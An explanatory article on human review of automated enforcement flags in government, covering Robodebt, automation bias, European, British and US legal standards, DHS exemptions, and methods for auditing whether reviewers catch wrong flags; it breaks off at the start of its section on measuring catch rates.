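# Human review of automated flags in government enforcement

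## How a flag becomes an enforcement action

Governments use human review of automated flags as a safeguard when software helps decide whom to penalise. The software flags a person or a record, and an official checks the flag before the agency acts on it, or sometimes afterwards. Agencies use such software to find candidates for benefit cuts, fines, arrest, visa revocation and removal from voter rolls. The practice is decades old. In 1982 the audit office of the US Congress told a Senate hearing that comparing databases was a fairly cheap way to find mistaken payments, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026).

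A flag is any machine output that singles out a person or record for possible enforcement. Some flags come from machine learning, in which a program derives its own scoring rule from past cases. Many come from much simpler methods, such as a fixed threshold or a comparison of two lists. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report to the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, argues that the issue is automation and the work it takes over from officials, rather than the technology itself. In review, too, what matters is whether the reviewer could discover that a flag is wrong and whether the case would then stop, not whether the flag came from a neural network or a spreadsheet formula.

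### From a tax record to a stopped payment

Ruth, an invented claimant, cooks in a hotel for half the year and claims income support for the other half. While claiming, she truthfully reports zero earnings every fortnight. The hotel reports her wages to the tax office as a single annual figure, $13,000. Once a year, the benefits agency obtains the tax office's file, and a program compares it with what claimants declared. The program finds $13,000 in Ruth's tax record but no declared earnings, so it flags her.

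The program then sends Ruth a letter asking her to explain the difference within 21 days, but she has moved and the letter goes to her old address. When the deadline passes, the program calculates an overpayment, records a debt and stops her current benefit. She finds out when the money doesn't arrive.

A human could have intervened at almost any point. The analyst who wrote the comparison could have excluded the months when a person was not claiming. An officer could have opened Ruth's file before the letter went out and seen that she claims every winter. After the deadline, an officer could have phoned her or asked the hotel for its payroll sheets before stopping the payment. An appeals officer could still restore the benefit, but Ruth has to start the appeal herself, and by then she will have gone without the money.

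The flag on Ruth was a wrong flag because the enforcement action against her would not be justified, even though the program ran exactly as its designers intended. Official bodies do not always count such flags as errors. As Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017) examined a real Australian system of this kind in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. He found that about 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt after contact with the person, but he objected to calling that figure an error rate. For the agency, these were inquiries that found no debt, but anyone judging the review would count them as wrong flags, because the reviewer's job is to catch them.

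The default outcome is what happens to the flagged person if no official or affected person acts. For Ruth, it was a stopped payment. If the agency had kept paying her until an officer made a decision, she would have lost no money because of the lost letter. Independent evidence is information about the case that does not come from the system or data that produced the flag. The hotel's payroll sheets and Ruth's bank statements would qualify, but a second look at the tax office's annual total would not, because the flag came from that total.

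An agency that puts an officer's name on each of these cases has at least nominal review, meaning a review step that exists on paper, whatever its effect on outcomes. For review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the evidence, time, competence and authority to reject a flag, and must in fact reject wrong ones. The wording varies across statutes and regulators, but the last condition is the one an outsider can test against case records.

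### Three forms of enforcement

In the most familiar arrangement, an official reviews the flag before anything happens to the person flagged. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay system checks intended payees against databases such as death records. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system does not stop payments, and a match does not necessarily mean that the payee is ineligible. The paying agency is supposed to look into the match further.

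Elsewhere the software triggers the action and review comes later, if at all. The best-documented case is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that Glenn examined, which raised debts against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared each fortnight's figure with what the person had declared. It then asked the person to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they did not, the agency demanded repayment.

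The outcome of such a design depends heavily on what happens by default when a person does not reply. In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, in an overview that the Tasmanian Times reprinted as *Report* (2023), noted that letters about debts several years old went to whatever address the department still held. Many of those people had moved or had stopped checking their government mailbox, and they incurred debts because they did not reply.

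A bulk query starts from a whole population instead of a case. An agency runs everyone's records against another agency's database, and officials then act on the list of matches. Britain's National Fraud Initiative does this across the country every two years, using records from councils, police and pension authorities, health trusts and others. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* instructs the bodies that receive matches to investigate them before assuming fraud. A bulk query is therefore also supposed to end in human review, but whoever runs it may not hold the evidence that would explain a match. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture has been collecting state food-benefit records to look for fraud and duplicate enrolment. USDA (2026) says that it did not request the employment, bank and property data that states use to verify claims. An official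 who wants to check a match against that data would have to ask the state for it.

One programme can move between these forms while its purpose stays the same. Glenn describes how, before Robodebt, the Australian department's matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. They contacted the person, and if that failed, they used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed them to average an annual figure only after they had tried every other way to find the person's actual fortnightly income.

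From July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand under new instructions and no longer asked employers for records. If someone did not answer within 21 days, the officer averaged the tax figure and raised the debt. Full automation followed in September 2016. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four successive names for the process up to late 2019.

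The middle stage is relevant whenever an agency says that a human looks at every case, because a human did handle all 100,000 of those files. The review helped people who replied, since they spoke to an officer who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. For people who never replied, the officer applied by hand the same rule that the department was about to build into software, and had no independent evidence to check the result against.

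### How a flag can be wrong

Some flags name the wrong person because clerks mistype the names, dates of birth and identity numbers used to join records. Matching rules can also cause errors. The inspector general of the US Social Security Administration found that the agency's components had built their verification systems separately and applied different matching criteria, so some records failed to match when they should have. SSA OIG's *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of Its Programs* (2026) estimates that a one per cent increase in verified matches could mean millions more accurate matches a year. An agency that treats failed matches as suspicious may wrongly flag people whose records should have matched.

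Other flags are based on records that were once correct but are now out of date. The Congressional Research Service describes an agency that pays a claimant using the best income data it has, then learns that the data were old. The delay favours the claimant in that example, but it can also harm someone who has lost a job that the database still shows.

The hardest flags to catch rest on a record that is true and current but does not justify the action. Ruth's tax record is correct to the dollar. Suppose that she earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she was claiming. Averaging gives $500 for every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the program concludes that the agency overpaid her by $200 in each fortnight of her claim:

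(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600

The true overpayment is zero. Robodebt made this mistake on a large scale by averaging annual income, although Australian law tied entitlement to what a person actually earned each fortnight. One woman in Glenn's case files, a student with several casual jobs, agreed that the annual totals were right and received a debt of $4,386.09. After she supplied payslips and an officer reassessed the case by hand, the debt fell to $507.55. The government eventually cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

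These faults call for different checks. Comparing dates of birth may reveal a mistaken identity, and a fresh extract from the database may correct an outdated record. Neither check would have helped Ruth, because her reviewer needed to know the benefit rule and when she had worked. Rechecking the tax figure would not have helped either.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has the right evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking further, even when available evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft and described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of carefully looking for information.

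A laboratory study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows the effect clearly. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Students were told that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. She calls these commission errors. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain the errors, since the students guessed that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time and the true figure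 was 94 per cent.

The aided group nevertheless did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. A tool can improve the average result and still make its users worse at noticing its mistakes. In a benefits office, an officer who confirms a wrong flag even though payslips in the file contradict it makes a commission error. An officer who checks only what the software highlighted, and misses that the claimant's address is years old, makes an omission error.

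The participants were undergraduates earning course credit rather than caseworkers, and they could see the contrary evidence on the same screen as the bad advice, whereas a caseworker often has to request it. This difference also limits what automation bias can explain. The Australian officers who averaged incomes in 2015 had no payroll records to check because the department had stopped collecting them, so training the officers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

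### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most direct challenge to human review as a safeguard. It surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

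Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions no longer applies once an agency adds someone to click a button. People in many courts and agencies do have real discretion, but the studies he cites find that people are poor judges of when to depart from an algorithm's advice. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. The policies that ask for meaningful input do not define it, and the conditions they suggest do not reliably help. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training does not eliminate automation bias. Agencies also expect their staff to spot an algorithm's errors, even though they usually adopt the algorithm because it predicts better than those staff do.

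Green also concludes from this that a safeguard that does not work lends legitimacy to faulty systems. Agencies and vendors can advertise the software's accuracy and, when someone objects, point to the human who has the final say. If harm follows, that human takes the blame. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face match. The police chief faulted "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had himself put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight with evidence before using either.

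The argument about legitimacy depends on the argument about ability, and the evidence Green cites for the latter is not conclusive. Much of it concerns predictions that nobody can verify on the day of the decision, such as whether a defendant will offend again. But a flag on a benefit claimant usually concerns something in the past that payslips could confirm or refute. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Reviewers may therefore fail because agencies deny them evidence and time, and might do better with both.

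Defenders of automation answer that officials working without software make mistakes too. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that digital procedures should be judged by whether they work better than human ones, not by whether they are perfect. In a short essay for The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they list fatigue, faulty memory and racial bias among the failings of unaided decision-makers, and ask agencies to compare any new system with the process it would replace. Green accepts that algorithms can out-predict public servants, so the two sides disagree less about the software than about what a reviewer adds to it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift heavily towards whatever the machine handles. A fair comparison therefore has to test people and software together as well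 as separately.

The number of people affected matters as well as the percentage. Glenn found that about the same share of cases, 20 per cent, ended without a debt under the old manual process and the automated one. That share of 20,000 cases a year is about 4,000 people. The same share of the roughly 783,000 interventions the department planned for 2016–17 would be more than 150,000.

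## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Green objected that policies asking for "meaningful" human input left the word undefined. Several legislatures and regulators have partly defined it, usually to decide which other rules apply. In Europe and Britain, people have extra rights when no human was meaningfully involved in a decision about them. US federal agencies have testing and monitoring duties when they rely on an AI output as a principal basis for a serious decision. An agency that can show genuine review avoids some of these obligations, which gives it a reason to overstate its reviewers' role.

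### Europe's limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit or imposing a fine would normally qualify. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive sets a similar limit for police. Neither article distinguishes between types of software, so the simple comparison that flagged Ruth would count as automated processing, as a neural network would.

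The exception that matters most to governments lets EU or national law authorise a fully automated decision, as long as that law also protects the person's rights and interests. A parliament can therefore permit fines that no official reviews. Organisations can also automate decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those cases, they must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

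European regulators anticipated the tactic Green describes, in which an agency tries to avoid the rules by adding an official who approves everything. In guidelines quoted in the Dutch privacy regulator's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), they wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised the guidelines in 2019. It said that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that they should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors rather than apply it routinely.

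To help agencies set up reviews, a March 2025 draft from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, lists questions for the people who design them. These include whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm had, and whether they can correct or disregard the data it used. If reviewers can't consider anything beyond that data, the decision may still be "solely automated" in law. The regulator gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer could resolve either with a moment's thought or a phone call, if the job allows it.

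The draft also covers workload, timing and the order in which reviewers see information. It says it is not a checklist, and it acknowledges that a factor should sometimes be left to the algorithm because reviewers have biases of their own. Still, its question about extra information is useful to ask any agency. The Australian officers who averaged incomes by hand in 2015 would have had to answer no whenever a claimant did not reply.

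The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, pays more attention to results. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the agency to presume the system is deciding on its own and to design the oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

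The EDPS also doubts that formal authority is enough, because staff may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right. An auditor could use these definitions as they stand, but they would be less useful to a claimant in court because the EDPS says the paper offers no legal interpretation.

### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a different way around Article 22, in which one organisation produces the score and another makes the formal decision. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

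The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have left the applicant unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

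Government enforcement often has the same structure. A tax office might score people for fraud risk and send the scores to a benefits agency, where an official signs the letters. After SCHUFA, a court deciding whether Article 22 applies can look at how strongly the official relied on the score, even though the official signed the letter.

However, the judges set no threshold for "strongly", and the case involved two separate organisations. It is less clear how far the ruling applies when one agency both scores people and reviews the scores. Such an agency can explain its own method, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller.

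### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk list includes many systems used in public benefits, policing and migration. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or override its output, or stop it. Another article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

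Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched from a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these authorities are the most likely to use the technology for enforcement.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reject wrong outputs, but it does not require evidence that they do. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Ruth's flag would probably fall outside it. Under the Act as passed, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for listed uses such as benefits and policing, to December 2027 at the latest. Anyone citing Article 14 against an agency would first need to check the date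 in the amended text.

### Britain's statutory test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The provisions of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) apply the same test to law enforcement. They came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

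Parliament did not define "meaningful". It told organisations to consider how far a decision results from profiling, and it allowed ministers to decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count.

The consequences of failing the test changed too. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency can now automate more decisions, but it must tell the person about any significant one and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

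The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation on 31 March 2026. Its test, set out in *Meaningful human involvement*, is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the output without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet this test, and neither does someone who only designed the system.

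Most employers the regulator had examined believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make automated ones. ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance does not cover police work, which has its own guide. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

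These British safeguards apply only if no official was meaningfully involved in the decision. If the agency wrongly believes that its review was meaningful, it will probably withhold them, and the claimant may never learn that there was anything to contest.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older duty can fill part of this gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the education secretary ordered a council to proceed with replacing its grammar schools. He doubted that it could select grammar-school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He had not found out whether the council could manage without those teachers, and the courts have since treated the case as establishing a duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding. Huq says officials who rely substantially on an AI recommendation should ask whether the system is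 suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the individual case. That would be a real addition, since a reviewer can read a thousand files without learning how often the software is wrong. The standard is lenient, though, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information.

### The American "principal basis" test

In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum's risk-management rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human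 review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives the requirement.

OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not automatically take a system out of this category. OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking individuals, assessing foreign nationals' risk and detecting benefit fraud. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, and OMB accepts in a footnote that AI may be part of one of these processes without its output being a principal basis for the result.

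M-25-21 has a large gap in its coverage of enforcement systems. Its definition of AI excludes software whose behaviour people have specified entirely through rules. An American agency could copy the income averaging behind Robodebt without having to provide any of these safeguards, because the arithmetic involves no learning.

Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, gives agencies a more detailed official reading of "principal basis" for federal hiring. The inquiry is "functional, not formal" and depends on whether the official's own judgment or the AI output supplied the justification for the decision. An official who checks the application documents and would reach the same result from them alone has made an independent decision. If the official's reasons merely repeat the AI's, or if officials in practice ratify its outputs without looking at the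 record, the output is a principal basis "notwithstanding the nominal review step". Kupor directs the federal personnel office, so this guidance does not govern immigration enforcement, but it interprets the same OMB test.

State law can be more specific about the reviewer. Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition requires meaningful human review of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It defines this as review or oversight by one or more people who are trained as the law prescribes and have authority to alter the decision. The training covers what the software can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. The definition does not mention independent evidence or time to examine it.

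### The tools that Homeland Security exempts

An agency's own reading of "principal basis" can determine whether an AI use counts as high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January 2026 inventory of AI uses listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It listed another 46 that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that DHS had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the technology supports a decision without being the principal basis for it. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law enforcement uses that DHS did accept as high-impact.

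One exempted tool is a set of surveillance towers at the border. Their software scans camera images for people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether something is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) quotes the inventory entry, in which the department argues that the software "merely alerts" agents to things that its makers trained it to detect.

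Another is ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, which the company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The inventory describes generative AI that helps officers extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS considers ELITE exempt because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses converted into a standard format) and are not a principal basis for significant decisions.

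DHS has a reasonable case on arrests. An agent who responds to a tower alert can see whether a person or a cow set it off, and needs other grounds to detain anyone. A cleaned-up address does not make someone deportable either. OMB's footnote allows for this kind of supporting role, and the word "principal" would add nothing if every output that influenced an official counted as a principal basis.

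Critics reply that DHS is looking at the wrong decision. Froude points out that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the towers' alerts determine where armed officers go, and an encounter with those officers can be serious even without an arrest. She also claims, more broadly, that people cannot independently review an AI output once they have seen it. That claim is too strong to serve as a legal test because it would rule out nearly all review, but her point about where agents go does not depend on it. Just Security, writing about an earlier DHS inventory, also made the textual argument that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one.

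The objection is stronger for ELITE, because reports of its use do not match the department's description. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE material, first reported by 404 Media, on a tool that maps potential deportation targets, compiles dossiers on them and scores how likely an address is to be current. Later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. If that is right, officers use ELITE to help decide which neighbourhoods to visit and which doors to knock on.

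Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that there is no public information on how accurate ELITE is, what human review accompanies it or how ICE trains agents to use it. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment.

OMB requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each such exemption, as far as law and government policy allow. DHS has done this inconsistently. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that in July 2026 DHS downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had previously entered. DHS did explain another downgrade, and it moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits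 of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### An official who never refuses

Suppose an officer in Ruth's benefits agency reads every flagged file. She has been trained and has authority, in writing, to reject any flag. After 2,000 files, she has not rejected a single flag. For the comparison, assume that each standard below applies to her work.

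| Standard | What it turns on | Does her work count as review? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Real influence on the decision, and how strongly it draws on the score | Doubtful unless the agency can show that she assessed the cases |
| AI Act Article 14 | Whether people are able to oversee and override the system | Yes |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, with authority, discretion and competence | Probably, if she can show real consideration |
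| Washington State's 2020 law | Training and authority to alter the decision | Yes |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | Her review does not settle the question |
| EDPS paper (not law) | Whether her involvement improves decisions | No, if any of the flags were wrong |

A reviewer who confirmed all 2,000 flags she received has not necessarily failed. If every flag was correct, she was right to confirm them all, and a law requiring a quota of refusals would push her to reject correct flags. If 5 per cent were wrong, she let about 100 people face unjustified action. Her uphold rate is 100 per cent in both cases, so a court or auditor needs another way to find out how many flags were wrong.

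Without that information, whether her review meets the European and British standards depends on what the agency can prove about her reasoning. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the British regulator's view that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Notes of what she checked, and against what evidence, would help her a good deal, but a log showing that she opened each file would not be enough. If the flags came from another body, her position would be harder under SCHUFA, because a perfect record of agreement resembles the pattern the German court found, in which a low score nearly always led to refusal.

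Under Kupor's hiring guidance, an investigator would also look at the reviewer's written reasons. A reviewer who cites payslips and dates of employment has probably supplied her own justification. If her reasons repeat the text of the flag, the system's output was a principal basis for the decision, however long she spent reading.

The consequences of a failed review also differ. Under the GDPR, the agency may have had no right to make the decision that way unless an exception applied. In Britain, it would owe the claimant notice and a chance to contest the outcome. An American agency would have to carry out the testing and monitoring that OMB requires, obtain a waiver, or stop using the tool, but none of those steps would by itself restore a payment the agency had already stopped.

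## How to measure whether reviewers catch wrong flags

An auditor can find out in four steps whether the officer who confirmed all 2,000 of her flags let wrong ones through. The auditor traces what happens to a flag, estimates what share of flags are correct, compares that with the share that reviewers confirm, and tests directly how many wrong flags they reject. The last step takes the most resources, and it is sometimes unnecessary because the third has already answered the question.

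### Trace what happens to a flag

An auditor can learn how flags were reviewed in practice by picking a few dozen closed cases at random and reading them alongside their time-stamped logs. For each case, the auditor works out who saw the flag, what they opened, and when the payment stopped or the letter went out. This gives a better picture than the agency's written procedures, which describe the review it intended.

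| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the flag? | Case logs, staff rosters | Nobody, unless the person complains |
| What else does the reviewer see? | The reviewer's own screen and access rights | Only the data that produced the flag |
| Does the consequence come before the review? | Dates of the action and of the decision | The payment stops first |
| What is the default outcome? | System settings, cases where a deadline passed | The penalty takes effect |
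| Does rejecting a flag take more work than confirming it? | Forms and sign-offs for each choice | One click to confirm, a written report to reject |

The sample has to include people who never replied, since Robodebt treated them differently from people who did. More generally, one process can contain several levels of review. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who considers the successful candidate's profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An auditor who watched only the first decision would overestimate how carefully the manager reviews candidates. The audit therefore needs to trace each path separately and later produce separate figures for each.

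The answer to the last question in the table can limit how many wrong flags a reviewer catches. Suppose an officer must clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day, and confirming a flag takes one minute while rejecting one takes fifteen. She can reject at most 20. If 80 of the 200 flags are wrong, she can catch at most a quarter of them, however good her judgement is.

Agencies sometimes deliberately make a flag harder to dismiss than to confirm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the hotline that uses Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the calls that the software scored as most dangerous. An agency might reasonably require this to avoid missing a case of abuse, but the requirement still pushes reviewers towards confirming flags, and the auditor should record it.

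The auditor should also check that rejecting a flag stops the action, and that the flag doesn't come back when the program runs again the following month. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), points out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it.

If the trace shows that nobody looks at a flag before the penalty takes effect, there is no prior review to measure. Precision is still worth estimating because it shows how many people the agency penalises wrongly.

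### Estimate precision

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It can be surprisingly low even when the software rarely makes a mistake about any given person. Take a database of 10 million records that contains 1,000 true cases of fraud. The system finds 900 of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. But "everyone else" is 9,999,000 people, so it produces about 1,000 wrong flags:

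precision = 900 / (900 + 1,000) ≈ 47%

More than half of the 1,900 flags are wrong. A vendor could truthfully say this system is right about 99.99 per cent of innocent people, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude that 99.99 per cent of flags are correct.

Precision also depends on whom the agency searches. Suppose it first tried the same software on 10,000 records that investigators already found suspicious, and 1,000 of those were true cases. With the same error rates, the system would again find 900 and would wrongly flag about one person, so its precision would be 99.9 per cent. That figure is almost no guide to precision in a search of the whole population, so the auditor has to estimate precision on the flags the agency actually acts on.

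Nobody knows the number of true cases in advance, so the practical way to estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, is to draw a random sample from all the flags and investigate each one thoroughly, using independent evidence such as payroll records or a call to the person. If 240 of 400 sampled flags turn out to be correct, precision is about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

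The auditor should write down what counts as correct before opening the first file. An agency that counts every true discrepancy between two databases as a correct flag will report a much higher figure than one that counts only flags that would justify the action. Some files will remain unresolved, and leaving them out can distort the result. If 220 of the 400 flags are correct, 140 are wrong and 40 are unresolved, precision in the sample is between 55 and 65 per cent.

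The share of flags that an agency's own reviewers confirmed, which agencies often already have, doesn't measure whether reviewers catch wrong flags. Using it that way means counting every confirmed flag as correct and every rejected flag as wrong, which assumes the reviewers are always right.

### Compare the uphold rate with precision

The uphold rate is the share of all flags that reviewers confirm. It mixes together two things that an auditor wants to keep apart, namely how reviewers treat correct flags and how they treat wrong ones. Let p be precision, a the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold, and b the share of wrong flags that they uphold. The uphold rate u is then

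u = pa + (1 − p)b

The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject, is 1 − b. An agency can usually supply u from its case system, and the sample gives an estimate of p. That leaves two unknowns in one equation, but a can't be more than 1. Giving the reviewers the benefit of the doubt and assuming that they upheld every correct flag yields a minimum for b:

b ≥ (u − p) / (1 − p)

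Suppose that precision is 0.60 and reviewers uphold 95 per cent of flags. Then b is at least 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5 per cent, so the reviewers catch at most one wrong flag in eight. The auditor can establish this without reopening any of their decisions. If the reviewers also reject a few correct flags, they catch even fewer wrong ones. For instance, if a is 0.98, b rises to about 90 per cent.

Now suppose that precision is 0.97 and the uphold rate is 97 per cent. The minimum for b is zero, because the reviewers may have upheld every correct flag and rejected every wrong one. But the uphold rate would be the same if they had rejected three flags in every hundred at random, or if they had upheld every wrong flag and rejected about 3 per cent of the correct ones.

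A high uphold rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers catch wrong flags. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on ways of making people pause before they accept an algorithm's output, notes that persistent agreement is "consistent with rubber-stamping", but it is also consistent with accurate software. A low uphold rate alone doesn't settle the question either. If 60 per cent of flags are correct (a precision of 0.60) and reviewers uphold 60 per cent, they may have judged every flag correctly or upheld flags at random.

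In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on oversight of AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. The formula supports this, since an uphold rate of 100 per cent means that b is 100 per cent whenever any flag is wrong. But the conclusion holds only if the operator has seen enough cases. With precision at 0.97, someone who has reviewed only 20 flags has a better than even chance of never having seen a wrong one, while someone who has reviewed 2,000 should have seen about 60.

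The minimum for b is also sensitive to small errors in p when precision is high. With an uphold rate of 95 per cent and precision of 0.90, reviewers upheld at least half of the wrong flags. If precision is really 0.93, the minimum falls to 29 per cent, and if it is 0.87, the minimum rises to 62 per cent. An auditor criticising an agency on this basis should use the highest precision within the margin of error, which gives the result most favourable to the agency. If that result is still damning, the auditor may not need to investigate further.

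### Measure the catch rate directly

The comparison often doesn't answer the question, so the auditor has to find out what reviewers do with flags known to be wrong.

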